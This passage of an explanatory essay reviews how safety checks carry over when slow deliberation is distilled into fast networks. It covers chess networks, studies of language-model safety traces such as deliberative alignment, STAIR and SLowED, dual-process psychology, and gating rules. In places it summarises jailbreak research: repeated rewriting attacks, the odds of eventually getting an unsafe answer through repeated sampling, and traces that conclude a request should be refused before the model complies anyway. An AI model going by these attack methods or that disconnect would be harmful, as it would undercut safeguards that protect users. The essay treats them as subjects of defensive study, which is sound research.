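This kind of training can reward a move only after the network tries it. Suppose the robot's student gives braking a 1% probability in a hazard that arises once in 10,000 decisions. It would brake there about once in a million decisions, so it would rarely have a chance to learn that braking works. Longer training might correct more of these errors, but it is hard for a student to correct them through its own experience when it so rarely tries the safe action.

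Training directly on the hard cases has a different drawback. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of BT4 only on puzzle solutions, excluding the test puzzles. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, more than any other version, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. A robot trained only on hazards might likewise handle hazards better but drive worse in ordinary conditions.

Another version used a standard penalty that encourages a network to spread its probability over all moves. Its top choice was still correct in 99.95% of mates in one, so a test of that choice alone would have missed the drop in the probability it gave to the solution. The geometric mean of that probability fell from 0.915 to 0.399.

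### A one-move check in unfamiliar positions

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's chosen move in one pass. They removed positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data to use them as tests. They also left out the usual mask on illegal moves, so the network had to learn the rules from examples.

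| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions (shuffled back rows) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial positions with 3–15 knights and 2–4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The right-hand column partly reflects how many good moves a position offers. An opening position may have several, while a puzzle usually has one. Even so, the network's ability to follow the rules held up much better than its ability to choose good moves, especially in the artificial positions.

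In complete games of standard chess, 99.92% of the model's moves were legal. If errors are independent, a model making 40 moves per game at that rate would attempt an illegal move in about 3% of games. Some of these errors may come from the unusual positions that arise when pawns promote.

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against Stockfish at five reduced skill levels. It came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, where the pieces start in a different order. On the website Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, its ratings in the two games were almost the same (1550 and 1571). The researchers suggest that Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting order, while people, like the network, rely on memorised patterns and openings.

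One rule of chess closely resembles a planner's safety check. A player may not move a pinned piece, one that shields its own king, if the move would expose the king to capture. Players can apply most movement rules by looking at the piece and the squares around it, but this one requires considering what the opponent could do next.

Of the 1,000 puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, 342 had a pinned piece on the board. The network made an illegal move in four puzzles, all among those 342. In one, it moved a pinned queen to a square where the queen would have given checkmate if the move had not exposed the network's own king.

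## Language models: safety reasoning distilled into shorter answers

A language model can deliberate by writing a reasoning trace before it answers. Suppose someone asks whether they can take a cold remedy on top of their usual paracetamol. The model might write in its trace that the remedy also contains paracetamol, calculate that the day's total would exceed the safe limit, and then advise against taking it. This is similar to the robot's planner predicting where an action leads and rejecting that action. A trace also gives the network more computation, because the network runs all its layers again for each new piece of text and can build on what it has already written.

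But a trace lacks the verified model that the robot's search uses. The robot's simulation follows fixed equations of motion, and a program tests each simulated position for a collision. In a trace, one network predicts the consequences, judges them and chooses the answer. No separate program checks the network's facts or ensures that the answer follows from the reasoning. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found cases in which the trace concluded that a harmful request should be refused, but the model then fulfilled it.

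### Three experiments that are easy to confuse

Researchers use the word distillation for several kinds of experiment with reasoning traces, and a change in safety has a different meaning in each.

| Experiment | What the student trains on | Does it still write a trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Traces about mathematics, logic or other tasks, with no safety content | Yes |
| Safety-trace distillation | Traces that consider risks and rules, with the answers | Yes |
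| Answer-only distillation | Answers without traces | No |

Of these methods, only distillation on answers alone removes the deliberation, as the robot's manufacturer did by shipping the network without its planner. Safety-trace distillation tests whether a student can learn to deliberate like its teacher. Reasoning distillation can also make a student less safe, but the teacher's traces contained no safety check for the student to learn.

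Some models also let the user switch between a slow mode with a reasoning trace and a fast mode without one. Switching involves no further training, so comparing the two modes is a different experiment from testing distillation.

### Which procedures a model could absorb

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of answer-only distillation. (The title uses psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking.) Llama-2-70B-chat first answered a set of questions using a slow procedure, usually several times per question. The researchers selected results based on agreement between the attempts, so they didn't need to know the correct answers. They then discarded the intermediate text and trained the same model to go straight from question to answer.

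One slow procedure rephrases a question before answering it. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, rephrasing raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 44.5%, and a student trained on the resulting answers scored 98% without rephrasing. Much of the student's gain came from practising the task, because a control student trained on the model's own direct answers reached 69.5%. On a second task, tracking a coin through a series of flips, the original model scored 56.1% without rephrasing and 77.2% with it, and the student scored 75.7%.

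Another procedure removes misleading material from a prompt before the model answers, so that hints about the user's beliefs don't sway the answer. The student skipped this step and resisted such hints about as well as the full procedure did. Yu and colleagues also distilled a procedure for judging two responses, which lists criteria, scores the responses on each and combines the scores. The student produced only four tokens (pieces of text) per judgement, yet agreed with human judges more often than the full procedure did.

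Step-by-step mathematics did not transfer. A student trained on 7,461 school-level problems with answers but no working performed poorly, however the researchers sampled its answers. This fits the limit on what a network can compute in one pass, since each step depends on the one before. However, only 56.8% of the training answers were correct, so poor data may partly explain the result.

These tests did not involve harmful requests, but they suggest that some safety checks would be easier to compress than others. A network might learn to recognise a leading question in one pass but still be unable to add up doses from several medicines.

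Later methods fall between keeping the written reasoning and dropping it. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes training student models on full reasoning traces for hard questions and on short answers for the rest. *DART* (2025) trains a small added module to reproduce the change that a written trace would make to the network's internal state. If this worked for safety reasoning, the network could keep a safety check without producing any reasoning text for a person to inspect.

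### Deliberative alignment removes the policy and keeps the trace

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a form of safety-trace distillation for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's written policies on subjects such as self-harm and illicit behaviour set out what a model should answer, what it should refuse and how. Each detailed policy is 5,000–10,000 tokens long. Together they would not fit in the model's prompt, and reading even part of them before answering every harmless request would be slow.

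In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) taught the policies instead. They gave a reasoning model a request and the relevant policy, and asked it to cite passages from the policy as it reasoned. A second model, which also had the policy, scored each result several times, and the researchers used the lowest score because a single reading might miss a problem. They then deleted the policy from the prompt and trained the student on the request, the reasoning trace and the answer, so the student had to learn both the rules and when to cite them.

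Reinforcement learning followed, with the judge rewarding good answers without access to the traces. Rewarding the traces directly might have taught the model to write deceptive ones.

In tests on a version of o1-mini, the trained model's trace cited the right policy for 75% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 27% for a model with no safety training. It also generally followed the policies better than an untrained model with a summary of all of them in its prompt. A version whose safety examples were all in plain English correctly handled 97% of encoded harmful requests and 69% of those in other languages. Adding encoded and foreign-language examples made no real difference (95% and 68%). The model with no safety training scored 65% and 44%. A student that had learned to reason about the rules could therefore apply them to forms of request that were missing from its safety training.

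Guan and colleagues contrast their method with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The model then trains on the revised answers but not on the criticisms, which makes this a form of answer-only distillation. Guan and colleagues argue that such a model never learns the principles. But their experiments vary which stage of training includes safety data, and don't measure how much worse the same student would do without its reasoning trace.

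### Bad habits and unreliable reasoning in safety traces

A student can also copy faults in its teacher's traces. Zhang, Loye and colleagues fine-tuned four reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful requests and 100 harmless examples. A safety classifier had approved all 1,000 responses. Under an attack that keeps rewriting a request until it works, the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response) fell only from 76% to 63%.

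The researchers found five risky patterns in the teacher's traces. Some traces never identify the harm. Others identify it but go back and forth on whether to help, or include dangerous details while explaining the problem. Some reach a refusal and then contradict it. In the fifth pattern, "weak vacillation", the trace firmly rejects the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking framing around it, such as a character the user wants the model to play.

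The classifier removed many examples of the other patterns, so the share of traces with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. When the researchers removed the other four patterns entirely, the student became no safer. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. Such thorough filtering would leave only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers instead told the teacher to refuse immediately and not consider alternatives. With the new traces, the average success rate of the rewriting attack was 13%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 2% in the original models to 7.5%.

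In these tests, short traces from GPT-4o, and even a fixed template that goes through eight categories of harm, worked about as well as the improved long traces.

Students can also learn to reason about safety without doing it reliably. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) distilled safety traces from seven teachers into six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In many cases where a student had given an unsafe answer, most of its eight responses were safe.

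This leaves room for improvement, but attackers can also improve their odds by repeating a request. If a model answers a request unsafely 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who asks eight times has a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang looked for a way to pick a safe response from the eight. Choosing the one the student generated with the highest confidence raised the attack success rate by 46–87% on three sets of harmful requests. A better method compares the student's internal state at the end of each response with that of the original model, before distillation, on the same text. The two states tended to be more alike for unsafe responses, so the method picks the response for which they differ most. This cut the attack success rate by 28–35% on average, but scores fell by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge.

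### STAIR, a safety-informed search over reasoning steps

The closest counterpart to the robot's planner is *STAIR*, which trains a language model on data from a tree search that takes safety into account. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first taught the model to reason in separate steps, using examples written by GPT-4o. They then ran a Monte Carlo tree search in which each node is a reasoning step and each simulation ends with a final answer.

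The model itself rates each answer for helpfulness *H* and safety *S*. Both ratings range from −1 to 1, and a positive *S* means the answer is safe. The score is

$$R=SH+2S=S(H+2)$$

Since *H* + 2 is always positive, every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. For example, a detailed answer to a harmful request, with *H* = 1 and *S* = −0.8, scores −2.4, while a refusal with *H* = −0.5 and *S* = 1 scores 1.5.

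This ordering holds for final answers, but if the search averages scores in the usual way, it may not hold for the steps that lead to them. Suppose a step has a 90% chance of leading to a safe, helpful answer worth 3 points and a 10% chance of leading to a harmful one worth −3. Its average is 2.4, so the search ranks it above a step that always leads to the refusal, worth 1.5. Within the tree, enough helpfulness can therefore outweigh the penalty for harm.

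Next, the researchers paired steps that continue the same partial trace and trained the model to favour the one with the higher search value. Unlike training on visit counts, this method includes the rejected step in the training data and directly lowers its probability relative to the better one. They ran the search and training three times and tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests combined with known attacks. Higher scores mean safer responses.

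| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Safety score under attack |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 |
| After learning to reason in steps | 0.65 |
| After one round of search and training | 0.70 |
| After two rounds | 0.80 |
| After three rounds | 0.88 |
| Three rounds, with a search at run time | 0.94 |

The final model kept most of the improvement when it answered without searching. However, about half of the gain from 0.41 to 0.88 came before the first search, from learning to reason in steps. Another method, which also trains a model on its own ratings but uses neither reasoning steps nor a tree search, scored only 0.46. Because that method lacks both, the comparison can't show how much the search contributed.

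STAIR is a case of safety-trace distillation because its final model no longer searches over possible reasoning traces but still writes one before answering. The check inside the search also depends on the model's own safety evaluations. If the model fails to classify an answer as dangerous, the search will reward that answer, much as KataGo's search relied on its network's mistaken evaluations.

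Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simplified version of deliberative alignment, without reinforcement learning, on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's safety score on plain harmful requests rose from 0.56 to 0.98, but under the rewriting attack it rose only from 0.30 to 0.58, compared with STAIR's 0.79.

### Safety lost through ordinary reasoning distillation

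In *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning distillation with no safety content. They trained three small models on a larger model's solutions to difficult reasoning tasks and then gave them 80 harmful requests. They compared ordinary distillation with their own method, SLowED.

| Student | Safe responses: before | After ordinary distillation | After SLowED | Accuracy on the trained tasks: ordinary / SLowED |
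|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0% | 16.3% | 68.8% | 64.5% / 36.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% | 47.1% / 33.1% |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 71.3% | 45.0% | 66.3% | 52.1% / 24.1% |

The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning erased some of the safety behaviour the students already had. SLowED is designed around this idea. After each pass through the training data, it measures how far the student's weights have moved. If *θ* is the list of weights before the pass, *θ′* is the list after it, and the distance between them exceeds a limit *τ*, the method pulls the weights back to

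$$\theta+\tau\,\frac{\theta'-\theta}{\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert}$$

It also leaves out the half of the tokens in each trace that the student was already most certain about. With these restrictions, the students kept most or all of their safe responses. They learned the trained tasks less well than with ordinary distillation, but did slightly better on average on unfamiliar tasks.

Another result in the study supports this explanation. One distillation method cut Qwen's safe responses from 55% to 17.5% without making it better at the reasoning tasks it was trained on, where its accuracy fell from 17% to 13%.

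Larger models can be affected too. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with the original models. An attack that adds text to the request succeeded 7.9% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct before distillation and 58.6% after. They report that distillation generally made models less safe whether or not the models wrote a trace. This fits the erasure explanation, since a fault confined to the traces would not affect a model that answers directly.

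Erasure can't explain all the results. Some of DeepSeek's students started from base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests, so they had little safety training to erase. Two of the distilled models also became more resistant to the attack that adds text. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment, unsafe responses tended to resemble the student's responses before distillation, which suggests that distillation had changed the student's behavior too little on those requests.

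A drop in safety after distillation is weak evidence that a teacher's check failed to transfer, because the student may have lost safe behavior it already had before distillation. Training a second copy of the student on the same amount of unrelated text would help show how much of that behavior fine-tuning alone removes.

### Turning the trace off at run time

Li and colleagues also compared fast and slow modes within the same models. The table shows the share of harmful requests from one test set, SorryBench, that led to unsafe text. In the slow mode, they counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the final answer was unsafe.

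| Model | Slow: trace unsafe | Slow: final answer unsafe | Slow: either unsafe | Fast: answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5% | 11.5% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.8% | 13.3% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.9% | 9.3% | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.6% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

On the combined measure, which counts the reasoning trace as well as the final answer, Qwen3-32B was unsafe about three times as often in the slow mode as in the fast one. Part of this difference arises because the trace gives the slow mode an extra opportunity to fail. Comparing only final answers reduces the ratio to about 1.9. The three Qwen models are still safer when they answer directly, but GLM-4.5-Air is safer when it reasons first.

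Whether the slow or fast mode is safer also depends on the attack. When an attacker could tamper with the beginning of the model's reply, slow modes were safer in most models and tests. On one set of requests, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to 35.2% in its fast mode and to none in its slow mode. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to detect the problem and recover.

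Guan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning o1 did instead of switching it off. With more computation, o1 resisted the attacks in StrongREJECT better and followed complicated rules on legal and medical advice more closely, but its results on the other safety tests hardly changed. The extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly with requests that are hard to assess, while a brief check was enough for simpler ones.

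These results come from networks that learned to use a reasoning trace and then had to answer with less of it. A student trained to answer directly might do better, because training could move some of the reasoning into its single pass.

### Training a model to refuse without a trace

Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested this kind of training alongside their experiments with traces. For every harmful request, they trained the student on an empty trace followed by the same one-sentence refusal. The table shows attack success rates averaged over plain harmful requests and two kinds of attack.

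| Training data for harmful requests | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual traces | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| Traces from improved instructions | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short traces | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Template traces | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
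| Refusals with no trace | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

In three of the four models, training on refusals without a trace left the student far less safe than training with a short trace, and in the smallest model it did not change the average. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, became safer without a trace than with any of the traces. It already has a fast mode that starts with an empty trace, so the examples may have matched a format it already used.

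Refusal training also damaged other abilities in two of the models. Qwen3-14B's score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. Drops this large make it hard to attribute a model's safety results to the missing trace alone.

The experiment is also only a partial test of answer-only distillation, because no teacher deliberated over the answers. A fixed refusal teaches the student which requests to reject. A teacher that had considered each request might refuse one, answer another in full and give a careful partial answer to a third, so its answers would contain more information about the rules, even without the reasoning.

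A student can also keep reasoning when its trace is turned off. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3-8B's responses with the trace off averaged 3,719 tokens before further training. After supervised fine-tuning, they averaged 14,028 tokens, not far below the 17,556 that the original model used with the trace on. The deliberation may have moved into the answer, so a fair test of answer-only distillation must also limit the answer's length.

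Such a test would train two copies of one model on the same teacher's responses, one with the traces and one without. The requests should include some that need several steps of reasoning, like the question about the cold remedy. A student trained only on answers might learn to advise against combining any two medicines. It would appear safe if tested only on dangerous combinations, so the test also needs harmless ones to reveal that the student isn't adding up the doses.

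## When a fast system should stop and deliberate

The delivery robot's manufacturer could ship the planner along with the student network and run the planner only for difficult decisions. A rule, called a gate, would have to pick out those decisions before the planner runs, so it couldn't use what the planner would have found. If the gate uses the student's own estimate of whether a street is safe, it depends on knowledge that the student may have failed to learn.

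People face a similar problem when deciding whether to trust a first impression. "Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search," which introduced expert iteration, compares the method to fast and slow thinking in people. Psychologists have several accounts of when slow thinking takes over.

### Default answers and overrides

*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) distinguishes two types of thinking. Type 1 processes, which include instincts and thoroughly practised skills, run automatically when triggered and make little demand on working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processes depend on working memory and allow a person to reason about an imagined situation, such as a pedestrian behind a van, without confusing it with the real one.

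In this account, Type 1 processes quickly produce a default answer, which Type 2 processes may replace. Daniel Kahneman, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the names System 1 and System 2, took the same view. Other theorists believe both types run in parallel and the mind settles any conflict afterwards. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use on every decision.

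Experiments on logical arguments show what happens when no override takes place. In one argument, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, and 71% of participants accepted it. Only 10% accepted an equally invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Under time pressure, people relied more on believability and less on logic, whereas simply making the task harder should have made their errors more random.

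Evans and Stanovich expect people to override a default response when difficulty, novelty and motivation together justify the effort. But people who feel sure of their first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

Default responses work best in what Evans and Stanovich call benign environments, where cues are familiar and useful and nobody exploits people's reliance on them. The adversaries that beat KataGo created the opposite kind of environment by steering games towards positions that its network evaluated incorrectly.

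### The dispute over two systems

Many psychologists doubt that thinking divides neatly into two systems. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question whether two-system theories are coherent and whether the evidence supports them. They object, among other things, that the features supposed to define each system don't reliably occur together. Theorists have described one system as fast, automatic, unconscious and associative, and the other as slow, controlled, conscious and rule-based. Six such pairs of features allow 64 combinations, but a strict two-system theory would permit only two.

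Evans and Stanovich agree that the features often don't occur together. For example, a person can apply an explicit rule quickly and carelessly. They reply that Type 1 processes are defined only by being autonomous, and Type 2 processes only by using working memory to support hypothetical thinking. The other features are common but not necessary. Both have stopped using the names System 1 and System 2, which wrongly suggest that the brain has two distinct systems.

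The dispute has continued since this reply. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, argues that the default-and-override model resembles the single-process theory it is meant to oppose. Conway-Smith and West (2023), in *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition*, challenge the working-memory criterion too. The Common Model combines features of several computer models of the mind. In it, fast and slow thinking both need working memory, and their characteristics lie on a spectrum.

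The dispute matters little for the delivery robot, because its engineers built the planner and the student as separate programs. It matters more for language models, where one network produces both quick answers and long reasoning traces. In these models, speed doesn't reliably show whether a check took place, because the network may complete a check internally before giving a short answer, or produce a long trace without checking for the danger.

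### Habits that outlast their purpose

Animal experiments test more precisely whether behaviour still depends on its consequences. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then paired the pellets with a drug that causes nausea, so the rats no longer wanted them. Finally, he let the rats press the lever again but gave them no pellets, so they couldn't learn from pressing that the pellets had become unpleasant.

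With enough training, rats kept pressing a lever for food pellets they no longer wanted. After the pellets were devalued, rats that had earned 100 of them pressed less than rats whose pellets had not been devalued, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. The effect is harder to produce in people. De Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance between Goals and Habits*.

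Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards, describes the two kinds of behaviour as different calculations. A model-based controller predicts that pressing the lever will produce a pellet and then looks up what a pellet is worth now. A model-free controller stores a single value *Q* for pressing and adjusts it after each reward *r*:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q)$$

Here α sets the speed of learning. If a pellet's worth falls from 1 to 0, the model-based value of pressing falls to 0 immediately, but the stored value stays near 1 until the rat presses again and experiences the result.

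A distilled student has the same limitation. Suppose the manufacturer adds a heavier cargo box, which lengthens the robot's stopping distance. An engineer can immediately update the planner's safety check by changing one number in its model, but the student will keep slowing by the old amount until someone retrains it.

In *Uncertainty-Based Competition between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed a rule for choosing between the model-based and model-free controllers. Each controller estimates how uncertain its own values are, and the less uncertain one acts. Early in training, the model-based controller is less uncertain because it makes better use of limited experience. With practice, the model-free controller's uncertainty falls, while approximations in the model-based controller's search still add to its uncertainty.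 Control therefore passes from planning to habit, as it did in the rats.

Devaluing the pellets does not make the habit less certain, because the animal has not yet had any experience that contradicts the stored value. The gate therefore still selects the habit. This part of the analogy supports an inference about machines, because both controllers in the theory are reinforcement-learning algorithms. Low uncertainty means that a lot of past experience supports a value, but the reason for that value may have changed since.

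### When deliberation repays its cost

Time spent deliberating also has a cost. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray proposed that an animal deliberates only if the expected benefit exceeds the reward it gives up by waiting:

$$\text{VPI}>\bar R\,\tau$$

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the animal would gain on average from learning an action's true value. *R̄* is the animal's average reward per second, and *τ* is the time deliberation takes.

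Suppose an animal values the left path at 10 and the right path at 9, but there is a 20% chance that the right path is really worth 14. Otherwise the right path is worth less than 10, and the animal would still choose left after learning this. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore 0.2 × (14 − 10) = 0.8. If the animal normally gets 0.5 units of reward per second, thinking for one second gives up 0.5 and is worthwhile, but thinking for two seconds gives up 1 and is not. In the model, these probabilities come from the habit system's uncertainty about its values.

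The robot's manufacturer could build a similar gate. Suppose that running the planner costs 0.05, an accident costs 1,000, and the planner would prevent any accident. If the student estimates the risk as *p*, the robot should deliberate when

$$1{,}000\,p>0.05$$

or when *p* is above 0.00005, which is one in 20,000. Beside a van, the student estimates the risk at 0.00001. Its expected loss is 0.01, so the gate skips the planner. If the true risk is 0.05, the expected loss is 50, a thousand times the cost of deliberating. The gate applied its rule correctly, but the student's estimate was too low by a factor of 5,000. A gate driven by the student's confidence can therefore fail in exactly the situations where distillation lost the check.

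Testing whether the student's estimates are accurate on average may not reveal the problem. Suppose it estimates the risk of an accident as 0.00001 in each of 10,000 situations. The true risk is 0.000005 in 9,999 of them and 0.05 in the other. The average is almost exactly 0.00001, so the student is well calibrated, meaning that accidents occur as often as it predicts, but its estimates don't distinguish the dangerous situation from the rest.

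Running the planner on all 10,000 of those decisions would prevent the accident, but it would cost 500 to avoid expected losses of about 100. A gate that always caught the one dangerous situation would save 50 there, enough to cover roughly 1,000 deliberations. The manufacturer can therefore tolerate many false alarms, since the gate would still break even if it sent a tenth of all decisions to the planner.

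### Corrections that become intuitive

A missed override would matter less if the fast system had learned to give the corrected answer by itself. There is good evidence that people can learn to do this. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, used a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and together they would cost $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

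In a preliminary study, the researchers analysed results from 104 people who did not already know the answer to the original puzzle. Their accuracy rose from 21.2% on that puzzle to 68.3% on a similar one about fruit after they read a short explanation. They then read a second explanation and had at most 6.5 seconds to read and answer a third puzzle. Of the 89 who answered in time, 53.9% were correct. The third puzzle offered four possible answers and the first offered none, so guessing may account for some of the improvement.

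To separate intuition from deliberation more carefully, the main studies had participants answer first under time pressure while doing a memory task, then again with no time limit. Each of the first two studies had 99 participants, about half of whom were trained with explanations. Most of the trained participants then gave the correct answer the first time. In the third study, participants from the second study took the test again two months later, and their improvement had lasted.

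Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, found a similar effect in 147 French speakers, 70 of whom received training. They used the bat-and-ball puzzle and two other tasks. In one, participants learn that a group contains 996 writers and four construction workers, and that a person drawn from it at random is strong. Many say the person is probably a construction worker, although a writer is far more likely. After training, most participants solved the problems correctly without needing to deliberate. But *Boosting debiasing*, a study of repeated training in 120 adults, starts from the finding that a considerable number of people stay biased after a single session.

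The trained participants could solve new puzzles with different objects and numbers, but Franiatte and colleagues had given them a separate explanation for each of the three tasks. So the main result doesn't show that learning to avoid one error helps with another.

Even success on new puzzles leaves some doubt about what people learned. In bat-and-ball puzzles, the correct answer is always half the intuitive one, so a participant could learn to halve the first number that comes to mind. Boissin and colleagues left this trick out of their explanation. Franiatte and colleagues also included control problems, such as one with 140 adults and children in a park, of whom 100 are adults. The intuitive answer of 40 children is correct, so someone who always halves would get it wrong. But someone who halves only after reading "100 more" would solve both kinds of problem without understanding either,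 much as a robot could pass a test on vans without estimating where a pedestrian might be.

These studies only illustrate what might happen in neural networks. They show that a correction can move from slow to fast thinking in people, but those people were given a reason for the answer and already knew the arithmetic. A student network trained on visit counts receives only the result. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) also points out that some tasks, such as complex arithmetic, never become intuitive for most people. Step-by-step mathematics likewise failed to transfer when Yu and colleagues trained a language model on answers alone.

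### Soar and the missing condition

Soar, an AI program that John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed in the 1980s, is a closer parallel to distillation because it turns its own deliberation into shortcuts. It acts on if-then rules. When they don't settle what to do next, it reaches an impasse, sets a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions are the facts that the search used, so Soar can give the same answer without searching when those facts hold again.

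*Overgeneralization during Knowledge Compilation in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) examines chunks that leave out a condition on which the result depended. Such a chunk also applies in situations where the original search would have reached a different answer. This can happen when a conclusion depends on something being absent. Suppose the robot's planner sees a van and a clear pavement, finds no pedestrian who could step out, and decides to carry on. If the chunk records only the facts that were present, it becomes "carry on if there is a van and the pavement is clear", and no longer checks for a pedestrian.

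Soar deliberates only when it reaches an impasse. A faulty chunk prevents the impasse by supplying an answer, so the search that would have exposed the error never starts. The rules of the Common Model also fire automatically, which Conway-Smith and West attribute to the lack of any secondary evaluation.

Like Soar, a student network can lose a condition that is missing from its training record. An engineer can notice the omission by reading a Soar chunk, which lists its conditions explicitly, but a network's weights contain no such list.

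### Gates in current AI systems

Booch and colleagues suggest that an AI system should switch to slow reasoning when its fast part can't find a solution, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when someone will need an explanation. A rule based on danger doesn't have to depend on the fast part's confidence, but the system still has to recognise the danger, which in the van example comes from the hidden pedestrian. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't measure how well any rule for switching works.

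Speed and cost give companies a strong reason to use gates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), which Roitman drafted with help from language models, estimates that specialised fast models can make a decision in 10–70 milliseconds, while a large language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds. The language model can also cost 40–400 times as much per decision, depending on its size and how it is run. The guide covers systems that use the fast model's confidence to decide when to call the slow one. It also warns that the confidence language models express in words is poorly calibrated, and it lists calibration under distribution shift as an open problem.

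When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's instructions. OpenAI trained the router on signals that included users switching models, their preferences between answers, and measured correctness. Users who receive a confident but wrong answer about mixing medicines have little reason to switch, so model switching would probably miss the most serious errors.

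A gate misses a hand-over when it lets the fast system make a mistake that deliberation would have prevented. These cases are hard to count, because the deliberation never took place. The chess results of Miłosz and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their original network chose the wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and in 6,450 of them it gave the correct move a probability of at least 5%. In those positions, its preferred move therefore had a probability of at most 95%. A gate that started a search whenever the preferred move had a probability of 95% or less would have caught at least 94% of the errors, provided that the search then found the right move. A threshold of 85% would have caught at least 75%.

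So a network's confidence can be a useful warning, at least in chess puzzles. The figures don't show how often the gate would start a search when the network was already right, which determines how much extra computation it would use. They also come from ordinary puzzles, and confidence is less useful where the network is confidently wrong. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the games it lost to its adversary, so a gate based on that estimate would not have triggered further search.

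The manufacturer could measure missed hand-overs directly by running the planner on a random sample of the decisions that the gate let through. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sampled decisions without a missed hand-over. Even then, the planner would catch only the dangers that its own model includes.

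## Repeated rounds of search and distillation, and the alignment proposals built on them

So far, the robot's planner has stayed the same while the student learned from it. In expert iteration, the student also supplies the priors for the next search, so a gap in what it learned can change what that search examines. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a current version of this loop, in which each pass through the search tree combines the trained policy with the values already found.

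### When the student steers the search

AlphaGo Zero's search repeatedly tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

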